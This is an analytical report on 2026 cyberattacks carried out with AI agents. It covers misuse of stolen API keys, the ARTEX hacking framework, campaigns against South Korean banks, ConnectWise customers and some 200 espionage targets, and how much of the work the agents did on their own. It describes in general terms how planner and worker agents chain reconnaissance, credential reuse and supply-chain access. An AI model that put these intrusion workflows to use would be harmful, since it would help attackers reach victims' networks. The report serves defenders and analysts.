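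Stolen access is valuable because the owner pays the bill and seems responsible for the activity. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a company's paid model. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic could see these requests, but they appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

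Another Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from one AI vendor, then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The attacker hoped to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

### Who can see the traffic

If the group attacking the dental chain runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's maker sees no requests and has no account to close. The maker can put better safeguards in its next model, but the group can keep using the old one. Taking down the files doesn't affect copies people already have.

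The maker of an open model also loses a source of information about attackers, because the model runs on other people's computers. Anthropic, by contrast, used its study of banned accounts to improve the software that flags dangerous requests to Claude.

ThreatBook, the security company behind the free scaffold CyberStrikeAI, discontinued the open-source version after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies remain available.

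The Zhuhai operator's agent, however, sent its requests to DeepSeek's own servers rather than to a private copy of the model, so DeepSeek could have inspected them and closed the account. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek, but reports that OpenAI's systems refused some requests and disabled an account that OpenAI believes the operator used, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. In this case, the provider's choice of controls mattered more than the fact that anyone could download the model.

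Open model weights still weaken a provider's control over customers like this one. If DeepSeek had closed the account, the operator could have rented the same model from another company or run it on private hardware. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, which is probably why an operator with little fear of a ban would use the maker's service. In Kaspersky's case, Zorz writes that the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If she means the model itself and not just the software that called it, no AI company saw any of the requests.

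*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyber attacks harder to detect and punish. The cases from Unit 42, Hunt.io and CloudSEK complicate that argument, because the agents left detailed records that a person typing commands would not have produced. But researchers could read those records only because the attackers had left servers exposed, so the publicly known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. A more careful operator with a private model would leave evidence mainly in the victims' networks, where it can be hard to tell whether a person or an agent chose each command.

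## What happened in the ARTEX campaigns of autumn 2026?

The operator in Zhuhai had to adapt a general-purpose agent for hacking, but from July 2026 attackers could download ARTEX, a set of agents built for hacking. A developer using the name "Autumn-27", whom the Wall Street Journal has identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, had put it on GitHub as a free tool for penetration testers. In October, security researchers linked ARTEX to data thefts from South Korean banks, an attack on the customers of a software supplier, and a spying campaign against more than 200 organisations. Most of the public facts about these three campaigns come from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

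### How ARTEX divides the work

A user installs ARTEX on a server, connects it to a language model and controls it through a web console. The user enters a goal, such as getting into a particular company's network. Planning agents split the goal into steps and pass these to worker agents, which run the hacking tools. The results feed back into the plan, so each new step can depend on what earlier ones found. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes this loop as the general pattern for agentic frameworks and says one framework can run it against many targets in parallel.

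In an attack on the dental chain, one worker might list the exposed machines while another tests the booking system. A third might then find the administrator's password in the maintenance file. Once the planner has the password, another worker can try it on the payroll system and then on the file server. If the workers didn't share what they found, they would be little better than several scanners running side by side.

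The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the attackers' servers that researchers have examined. It attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards against use in cyber attacks.

### The South Korean banks

*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October by the US security company CrowdStrike, linked ARTEX to data thefts from several South Korean financial firms. The attacks had started in late September. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

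The FBI later put the total for the campaign at about 67,000 people. South Korean regulators have confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). This attacker may not be responsible for all of these incidents. When CrowdStrike published its findings, it said the number of organisations affected was still unconfirmed.

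The attacker got in through minor systems. At one bank it was a service that lets loan brokers check an application's progress, and at another it was a system that supports employees' mobile work. Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated, told Moon that a bank that tests only its central banking system leaves systems like these exposed. A human intruder with limited time may never check a loan brokers' website, but an agent can do so with little extra effort. This makes banks' habit of concentrating their tests on important systems more dangerous.

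CrowdStrike found the attacker's tools by tracing one internet address that all the attacks shared. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had a public folder containing a file of Chinese-language instructions for an AI model on how to carry out penetration tests. The file also contained a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main server. Its folders were also open and contained ARTEX settings and records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. As in the Zhuhai case, investigators learned so much because an attacker had left files where anyone could read them.

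ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. Press reports also say that the attacker used Claude, for example to ask where people sell stolen Korean data. But The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used Claude Code sessions to run two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Some of what the reports call "Claude" may therefore be Anthropic's Claude Code software running another company's model. The same ambiguity exists in the campaign that Hunt.io found in June.

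In one of the recorded sessions, somebody asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details that may identify the attacker, including an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong province. Headlines soon followed, including The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably the attacker's own, but the résumé could have been for a friend or a false identity.

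CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in its broader conclusion that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. It inferred the language from the Chinese prompts and the use of a Chinese-developed tool. The choice of tool was better evidence in September than it would be now, because a widely copied English translation of it appeared only on 8 October.

Moon asked Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do. "All of it," Meyers replied. The tools found weaknesses in websites and exploited them, which used to take specialist knowledge. He also said the attacks worked because the systems had such poor security. The attacker's skill is harder to judge. If the résumé was for a job as a security researcher, the attacker may have known more than a complete beginner.

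### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise customers

On 21 October, two weeks after the South Korean findings, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a report on a more experienced user of ARTEX. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0940 and considers it aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organisations, including governments, arms makers, banks and energy companies.

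Its best-known attack went through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing IT systems. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service backs up customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it needs wide access to their accounts. The attackers obtained credentials belonging to the service and used them to approach customers' systems as if they were the backup software. This is a supply chain attack, in which an intruder reaches many organisations through a supplier they all trust. If the dental chain had used the service, strong staff passwords and a second login factor would have given it little protection.

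In its summary of the attack, Microsoft said that Storm-0940 reached more than 2,250 tenants (individual customers' separate areas in a cloud service) and made 2,900 login attempts a minute. Kapko's account of the details suggests that these figures come from different events, although the summary reads as if they describe one.

The 2,900 was the peak rate of failed logins in an earlier operation. Over four days ending on 14 October, Storm-0940 tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations, failing more than 151,000 times and never getting in. About 111,000 of those failures came on 11 October, and nearly 98% of all the activity received a lockout response, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The software kept guessing passwords for accounts that had stopped accepting guesses, which an ordinary script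 could also have done.

The attack through ConnectWise began the next day. The Hacker News reports that the agents "attempted to sign in" to the 2,250 tenants, while the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" them. The first wording is safer because Microsoft has not said how many customers the group compromised. Microsoft also warned that even a successful login does not prove that anyone looked at or stole data.

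Microsoft found that the agents went further at several customers, where they explored the user directory, added credentials that would let the attackers return, and changed which accounts had special privileges. Microsoft said that most of the targeting across the whole campaign failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations". In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The suspected ShinyHunters criminals in Anthropic's September report took about as long, but they started with a stolen developer token.

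Those three hours matter more to a defender than the thousands of failed logins. An attack that starts on a Friday evening could be over before a company without night staff has read the first alert. ConnectWise shut down some of its services on Saturday 17 October, two days after the attack on its customers began, and started to restore them the following Wednesday.

Huntress, a second security company, has also looked at the attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the company's data as consistent both with Microsoft's account and with scripted tools that an operator was steering. The data support Microsoft's general picture but can't show how much the agents decided for themselves. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940 because network addresses published by ConnectWise matched ones from Microsoft's own investigations.

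### Vapor Panda

The third campaign began on 17 October, the day ConnectWise shut down its services. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, attributes it to a China-based espionage group that CrowdStrike first identified in February 2021. In 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Storm-0940, another Chinese group, also uses ARTEX, but its campaign is separate, according to Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026).

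The targets were much more sensitive than loan brokers' websites. They included foreign ministries on several continents, and the presidency, prime minister's office and intelligence bodies of one European country. In the United States, the group targeted 19 organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors. It also targeted telephone and internet companies in the US, Belgium and the Philippines.

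CrowdStrike learned how the group worked from transcripts of the agents' activity, which it recovered from an exposed controller, the server that directed the agents. The group ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike has not identified. Planner and worker agents pursued several intrusions at once, while a person watched and stepped in with instructions, such as to collect administrators' passwords and find out which machines had security software.

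The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes some of the intrusions in these transcripts. In one, the agent received a set of login keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. It used them to gain an administrator's access and read people's mail. It found settings for the organisation's remote-access system in one user's sent messages and combined them with another key, apparently from a leak in May 2024, to go further. A skilled human intruder could have made the same connections between the old keys, the forgotten email and the leak, but the agent made them while the same software was working on other targets.

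CrowdStrike sees the campaign as an expansion of the group's established work of gaining access to networks, not a change of purpose. With ARTEX, a small team could pursue far more organisations than it could have handled manually.

### Nine victims or 140

Reports of the campaign give two victim counts from CrowdStrike, which measure different things. The Hacker News counts nine organisations with confirmed post-exploitation activity, while the headline of Kapko's article says the group compromised 140 targets.

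CrowdStrike confirmed that, after getting into nine organisations, the attackers planted malware, tried passwords on other systems and explored the network. The group had also tried passwords or searched for credentials at at least 12 other organisations, including American think tanks and European government bodies.

The larger number comes from CrowdStrike's statement to CyberScoop, Kapko's publication, that about 70% of the targets either had a confirmed compromise or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence in a successful intrusion. Seventy per cent of 200 targets is 140. In intelligence work, moderate confidence usually means that the evidence is credible but incomplete, so "about 140 probable or confirmed break-ins" would be a more accurate headline.

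If the intruders controlled the dental chain's booking server but had gone no further, the chain would count among the 140 but not among the nine. A group whose main business is collecting access could have many such cases. It may gain access to a ministry in October and not use it until somebody needs information from that ministry. The campaign was also less than two weeks old, and still running, when CrowdStrike published.

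CrowdStrike has not said how many of the 140 were confirmed, so the number of confirmed break-ins could be anywhere from nine to about 140. Nine is the better figure for damage known by the end of October, while 140 is more useful for estimating how many organisations needed to search their networks for an intruder.

A 70% success rate would be extraordinary against targets like these. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, and Microsoft says most of Storm-0940's attempts with the same tool failed. Vapor Panda may have picked organisations where it already had a promising way in, as the old login keys suggest. The target count may also leave out organisations that the agents scanned and quickly abandoned, which would make the success rate look higher than it was.

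### From release to official warning

The dates below show how quickly attackers began using the tool and how quickly others responded publicly. The last column counts from CrowdStrike's 7 October report, which was the first to publicly link ARTEX to an attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after first public report |
|---|---|---|
| July | The developer releases ARTEX on GitHub | – |
| August | Earliest misuse known to the FBI | – |
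| 7 October | CrowdStrike reports on the South Korean thefts | 0 |
| 8 October | The developer removes ARTEX from GitHub | 1 |
| 21 October | Microsoft reports on Storm-0940 | 14 |
| 29 October | CrowdStrike reports on Vapor Panda | 22 |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX | 37 |
| 30 November | CISA issues an alert about agentic frameworks in general | 54 |
| 5 December | The FBI widens its warning to the same class of tools | 59 |

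Attackers therefore used the tool for between five and nine and a half weeks before the first public report, depending on when in August the misuse began. They may have adopted it even faster than the table suggests, because Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August instead of July.

The developer reacted fastest, within a day of the report. In a statement on GitHub, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and said there would be no more public versions. By then, Storm-0940 had been using the tool for weeks. The attack on ConnectWise's customers came a week after the removal, and Vapor Panda's campaign started two days after that.

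The FBI's first alert came almost four weeks into Vapor Panda's campaign. It drew partly on research that security companies had already published, so specialists who followed the subject could have known much of its content earlier. It was probably most useful to everyone else, because it put the known techniques, indicators and defensive advice in one place under the FBI's name.

These are only the public dates. The FBI and CISA may have warned likely victims privately, and investigators may have recognised the August misuse only in retrospect. On 6 October, before any of the reports in the table, South Korea's Financial Services Commission warned customers of the hacked companies about fraudulent messages and loan scams. This helped people whose data had already been stolen, but not organisations that might be attacked next.

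The November alert appeared during a run of failures at Microsoft 365, the US aviation authority and several banks, and people wondered whether ARTEX was the cause. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged by 17 November linking any of the outages to it.

### More copies after the removal

Researchers can estimate ARTEX's spread because every copy's console shows the same icon in the browser tab, even in renamed versions. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 consoles visible on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 831 appeared before the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub and 7,596 afterwards. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

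Someone published an English translation on the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, nearly 18,500 GitHub users had bookmarked the translation, about ten times the FBI's estimate for the original's first ten weeks. Users had made more than 6,900 copies of the project on GitHub. The FBI also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

The removal failed to stop the spread, but the count can't show that it made the spread worse. CrowdStrike's report and the news coverage of the bank thefts came in the same week, and either could have led thousands of curious people to look for the tool.

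Many of the consoles belong to researchers or red teams rather than to real attackers. Red teams are specialists who attack their own organisation or a client to test its defences. Some consoles also appear twice, because the count is of internet addresses and a console gets a new one when it moves to another server. However, the count misses consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, where a careful attacker would probably put one.

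Lower figures in other reports don't necessarily conflict with the count of 8,427. The security company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles, as Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX*, and the FBI cited more than 1,600 for early November. Those figures are snapshots, whereas the 8,427 accumulated over almost six months, and half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. About 4,200 were online during the final week of that period, well above the early November snapshots. This suggests rapid growth, though different scanning methods may explain part of the gap.

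The number of versions makes it harder for defenders to use indicators of compromise, which critics had wanted from Anthropic a year earlier. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so a victim won't find a copy to fingerprint. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 modified versions and found that the agents replaced blocked network addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. A list of known addresses can still help an organisation find past intrusions in its records. To stop a new intrusion, defenders need to recognise behaviour the versions share, such as login attempts at exact one-second intervals.

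## How much of the work did the AI do?

Palo Alto Networks called the Zhuhai operation an "autonomous hacking campaign", although a person carried out every successful attack in it. The FBI's December notice describes "largely automated" attacks, yet The Hacker News summarises it as being about tools that people still direct. These descriptions can all be fair, because "autonomous" has at least five meanings and an attack can be highly autonomous in one sense and barely so in another.

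### Five meanings of "autonomous"

The simplest measure of the AI's work is the share of actions it takes. If an agent sends 990 of the 1,000 commands in an attack on the dental chain, its share is 99%. The share would still be 99% if a person had planned every step and the agent had only sent the commands.

A second meaning of autonomy concerns the decisions left to people. Which decisions they make matters as much as how many. Choosing to attack a dental chain rather than a hospital is one decision, but it determines who gets hurt. Autonomy can also mean how long the agent runs unattended. Someone has to stay at a desk if the agent asks for approval every ten minutes, but not if it runs overnight without asking.

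Some people call an agent autonomous only if it picks its own targets. This criterion is ambiguous, because a target can be an organisation or a single machine inside it. Another criterion is whether the agent can recover from failure. An agent that stops at the first rejected password needs a person to restart it, however much it did before.

The table compares four cases. "Unstated" means that the accounts in the top row don't contain an answer. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), one of those accounts, is a blog post that summarises CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda.

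| | GTG-1002 | Zhuhai session of 7 May | Storm-0940 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Anthropic | Palo Alto Networks | Greig | Kapko, The Hacker News, Trent |
| AI's share of actions | 80–90% of "tactical work" (estimate) | Apparently all, after the opening task | Unstated | Unstated |
| Decisions left to people | Targets, approval of break-ins, access to sensitive systems, final choice of data | The opening task; no later instruction recovered | Unstated | Steering at certain points, such as which passwords to collect |
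| Time unattended | Perhaps 2–6 hours in one example | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Who picked the targets | People picked organisations; Claude picked systems inside them | The agent picked products and machines | People, in The Hacker News' general summary | People, in The Hacker News' general summary |
| Recovery from failure | Adjusted to what it found; no recovery from a failed attack described | Changed its plan twice but never got in | Kept guessing passwords for locked accounts; otherwise unstated | Tried another route when blocked |

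The Zhuhai session looks the most autonomous of the four cases, and it is the only one without a break-in. It looks so autonomous partly because of a gap in the evidence, since a lost message from the operator would change the second row of the table. The two ARTEX campaigns reached far more organisations but have the most blanks in the table.

The entry for GTG-1002's unattended time comes from the database example, where the person's review came at the end. In Anthropic's other example, the person gave approval partway through, so Claude's one to four hours can't have been a single unattended run. The records that let Claude resume a job days later aren't evidence that it worked alone for days.

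### Human time in the GTG-1002 examples

Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort, and its two timed examples allow a rough check.

In the break-in example, a person worked for 2 to 10 minutes and Claude for 1 to 4 hours, so the person's share of the total working time was between 0.8% (2 of 242 minutes) and 14% (10 of 70 minutes). In the database example, a person worked for 5 to 20 minutes and Claude for 2 to 6 hours, so the person's share was between 1.4% (5 of 365 minutes) and 14% (20 of 140 minutes).

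These are extremes. If the short reviews went with the short runs, the human share was about 3–5%, well below Anthropic's estimate.

The two results don't contradict each other, because time and effort are different quantities. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and it doesn't define "effort". The timed examples also leave out much of what people did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operators spent 40 hours building their framework, and that Claude then spent four hours on each of 30 targets while a person spent ten minutes on each. People would account for 45 of the 165 hours, or 27%. If the operators reused the framework on 300 targets, the human share would fall to 7%, even though the time Claude and people spent on each target stayed the same.

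Shares of actions are even less stable, because they depend on what counts as one action. For the break-in, Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude and two for the person, which makes the human share 12.5%. For the database example, it lists nine for Claude and two for the person, or 18%. Both results fall within Anthropic's range of 10–20%, but this may be a coincidence. One of Claude's steps is to scan the target's systems, which can take hundreds of requests. If each request counted as one action and Claude sent 1,000 during the break-in, the person's two actions would make up 0.2% of the total.

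Anthropic's percentages also have different denominators. Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical work", while people supplied 10–20% of "total effort". The figures add up to 100%, but total effort presumably also includes choosing targets and planning the campaign, which people did. If so, people's share of the total should be larger than their share of the tactical work.

The number of human decisions is uncertain too. Anthropic's blog post put it at four to six critical decisions per campaign, but the full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the work against a single target. If the blog post does the same, the operation against 30 organisations could have required as many as 120 to 180 decisions, though many intrusions probably ended before a person had much to approve.

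### Forty commands an hour, or 1,500

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders working at a keyboard have typically sent up to 40 commands an hour over the past 15 years. With ARTEX, he said, the rate could exceed 1,500. That is about 37 times as many, though both figures are high-end rates rather than averages.

It isn't clear whether the 1,500 commands an hour came from one agent, one intrusion or the whole operation. Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, which is 360 an hour. Four agents at that pace would send 1,440, so the two figures are consistent if the higher one combines several agents. If the 1,500 commands were spread across all 200 targets, each target received only seven or eight an hour on average, far fewer than a busy human intruder would send. In that case, ARTEX let Vapor Panda attack more organisations at the same time but didn't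 speed up each attack.

A command rate, like GTG-1002's request rate, measures speed, not independence. A simple script can be just as fast, and an agent that plans a whole intrusion may send few commands while it waits for a slow scan to finish.

A high rate doesn't show skill either. Storm-0940's password guessing peaked at 2,900 attempts a minute, or 174,000 an hour. This was over 100 times Meyers's figure for ARTEX, but none of those guesses got the group into an account. In the dental example, an intruder who reads the maintenance file and tries the right password on the right server needs one command, while a poor agent might need hundreds.

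The amount of text the models processed is better evidence that they were making decisions, because an ordinary scanner doesn't use a language model. According to CrowdStrike's figures in The Hacker News, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments) in one intrusion. Agents often reread their earlier notes before each new step, so the same text can be counted many times. If each planning step involved 100,000 tokens, the total would represent 14,000 steps, which is a lot of planning but doesn't show whether the plans were any good.

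A more direct measure of independence would be how many commands the agents sent between one human instruction and the next. CrowdStrike may be able to calculate this, because Trent writes that the operator's messages in the transcripts it recovered carry a time stamp and a Chinese label meaning "human instruction". Neither he nor the press reports give a count.

### Supervisors, or something more

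The FBI writes that ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", and Microsoft describes the tool in similar terms in a passage that Greig quotes. Both statements describe what the software can do, not what people did in a particular campaign. These cases can be read as showing that people have become supervisors who set a goal, glance at the results and approve the next stage, but Vapor Panda's operator kept stepping in.

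*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises a CrowdStrike report on four attackers that gives stronger evidence for this reading. Two had sophisticated scaffolds and two had simple ones, but those with simple scaffolds still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to expanding such a campaign is the token budget (how much text the attacker can afford to have a model read and write) rather than the difficulty of the engineering. If a simple set-up is now enough, building the framework, which was one of the largest human contributions to GTG-1002's operation, takes less human work. The conclusion rests on only two attackers, though, who may have succeeded partly because their targets were weak.

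The other reading is that people still supply what matters most: the purpose, the targets, the approvals and the checks on the agent's results. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) offers some support for this. It names six groups that have abused the tool, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon, and says they use it to "accelerate their existing workflows". These groups had methods before they had ARTEX, and presumably knew whom they wanted to attack.

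Vapor Panda's operator also contributed technical knowledge. In one intrusion, the operator gave the agents login keys to start with. Trent reports that at a global pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The agents might not have found either starting point if they had been given a generic goal such as "get into this company", though nobody has tested that.

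The Zhuhai operation shows the difference in purpose most clearly. According to Palo Alto Networks, the autonomous attacks hit systems inside China indiscriminately, while the operator's manual attack on the Malaysian government body showed more deliberate intent. The operator may have asked for Chinese systems in the opening task, perhaps as a trial run, in which case the agent's choice of victims shows less about its judgement.

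The evidence for this second reading is good on the purpose of the attacks and the choice of organisations, but weaker on approvals. Anthropic doesn't report how often GTG-1002's operators refused or changed a plan. If they approved everything, their brief reviews were a formality. Checking results probably matters less now than in 2025, when Claude sometimes invented them.

People's contribution seems to be falling fastest in technical skill. Meyers credited AI with everything the attacker of the South Korean banks achieved, although that attacker may have known more than a beginner. The supervisor reading therefore describes the hands-on work fairly well, but it misses the person's role in deciding who gets attacked and why. A defender may care little about this distinction once an intruder is inside the network. It matters more for estimating the number of potential attackers, because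 far more people could carry out an attack that needs only a motive and a token budget than one that also needs expertise.

### What would tell the readings apart

The two readings imply different results when a person sets the goal and then leaves. If people only supervise, the agents should succeed about as often without them. If people contribute more than supervision, unattended intrusions should stall, end up targeting worthless machines or build on false results.

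The quickest test would be to check how often the human operator approved the agent's proposals. An operator who rejects or rewrites a third of them is shaping the attack. If the operator accepts 99 out of 100, the attack would probably have gone much the same without their review. Investigators could also identify what made each break-in possible, such as an old key or an unpatched flaw, and record whether a person or an agent found it.

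With more than 200 targets in 11 days, Vapor Panda's operator can't have given them all equal attention. Comparing the intrusions the operator steered with those the operator left alone could mislead in either direction, though. An operator might step in mainly when the agents are stuck, which would make human help look harmful, or mainly at promising targets, which would make it look more useful than it was.

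A fairer comparison would give beginners and experts the same version of ARTEX, the same model and the same practice network, and run a third set of agents without human supervision. If the experts did no better than the beginners, human skill would matter little. If the unsupervised agents did as well as both groups, supervision would also matter little, at least once somebody had chosen the target.

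Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence is in the transcripts that attackers left on exposed servers. For each of the nine organisations where it confirmed post-exploitation by Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike could publish the number of human instructions, the longest gap between them, and whether the agents were making progress when the operator stepped in.

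## How common are these attacks, and how much harm have they done?

Kapko reported that CrowdStrike had observed 126 attacks by AI agents in October 2026 as of the 30th, up from roughly 45 in September. Few figures are this specific. Governments have mostly described a rise without giving a number, and many of the larger totals in the news count all breaches, whether or not they involved AI.

### CrowdStrike's counts

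The October figure is 2.8 times September's. Kapko describes this as almost threefold monthly growth, but the comparison covers only two months. Part of the increase may also come from better recognition. CrowdStrike published its first findings on ARTEX on 7 October, so its analysts knew which traces to look for during most of that month.

It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. Vapor Panda alone targeted more than 200 organisations in the second half of October, with about 140 probable or confirmed break-ins. Both numbers exceed CrowdStrike's October count of 126, so that count can't include every organisation that agents targeted or broke into. CrowdStrike may count only what it saw on its customers' machines, or it may treat many intrusions by one group as a single attack.

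The company's other figures use different units. In early September, Adam Meyers said that the company had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that, according to Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*. That is a count of attackers, each of whom may carry out one intrusion or hundreds. On 2 December, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that almost half the attacks it had tracked over the past month were AI-assisted, as reported by Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*. "AI-assisted" presumably includes attacks in which a criminal asks a chatbot to repair a script and does everything else by hand. Kurtz gave no total, so his share can't be converted into a number of attacks to compare with October's 126.

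CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, and Kurtz gave his figure on a television programme for investors, where he also promoted the company's sales growth. That is a good reason to want a definition, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

### The wider rise in breaches

Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms what they had seen in October. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results, and the table lists the main ones.

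| Firm | Reported change | What the firm counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Fivefold | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Unstated |
| Sygnia | Threefold | Attacks | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Threefold | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Unstated |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents | Its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | Incident responders' workload | October 2025 |
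| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | Incident responders' workload | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | Incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Incident responders' workload | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat | Incidents | October 2025 |

Experts told Reuters that free AI agent tools had made hackers far more effective, but the figures don't separate attacks by agents from other attacks. Requests for help are especially easy to overcount. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. If three firms turn a company away before a fourth accepts it, that company could appear four times in the industry's count of requests but only once in its count of incidents.

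Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His company saw a surge in lower-level intrusions, while the number of severe incidents stayed level. Agents may mainly be adding low-effort attempts and shallow break-ins. Severe incidents could also follow later, because an intruder who gets a foothold in October may not use it until the new year.

In Japan, a strategist at the telecommunications company NTT told Reuters that attacks "have been skyrocketing", and official figures also show a sharp rise. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. AI is a suspected factor in many of these breaches, but the regulator's figure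 includes breaches whether or not AI was involved. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its clients to file reports, so there may have been fewer than 830 separate attacks.

### What governments have reported

CISA wrote in its alert of 1 December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks. The victims included civilian federal agencies (which exclude the military and intelligence services), state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had hit (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

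CISA listed five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. It found that they add speed and scale but don't change the techniques or the flaws that attackers exploit, so its advice is mostly familiar. It recommends fixing flaws promptly, using logins that resist phishing, setting boundaries within networks, exposing fewer machines to the internet and giving each account only the access it needs. It also advises organisations to store activity records where intruders can't tamper with them, rehearse their response and decide in advance who may cut off a compromised system. The advice most specific to agents is to watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

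The NCSC's notice of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reaches much the same conclusion. It reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and says organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, but it gives no figures. According to Martin, the agency also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The practice began earlier, since the FBI dates the misuse of ARTEX to August. The bureau published 102 network addresses linked to the activity (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests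 (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). On 30 November, it began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*).

*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) summarises warnings that other European agencies issued in the same fortnight. Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions carried out with an AI agent's help, in at least two sectors. Italy described a system in which one agent assigned tasks to five others and reviewed their results. These agents compromised many systems within hours, without human help, and sometimes wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security tools. The head of Germany's cyber agency warned that cheap autonomous attacks could bring "an avalanche".

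Canadian officials reported cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to privileged cloud access in under three hours. Microsoft gave the same interval for Storm-0940, so the two may be describing some of the same intrusions. Canada's cyber agency also contributed to CISA's alert, which refers readers to the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft. Because the notices overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate investigations would be.

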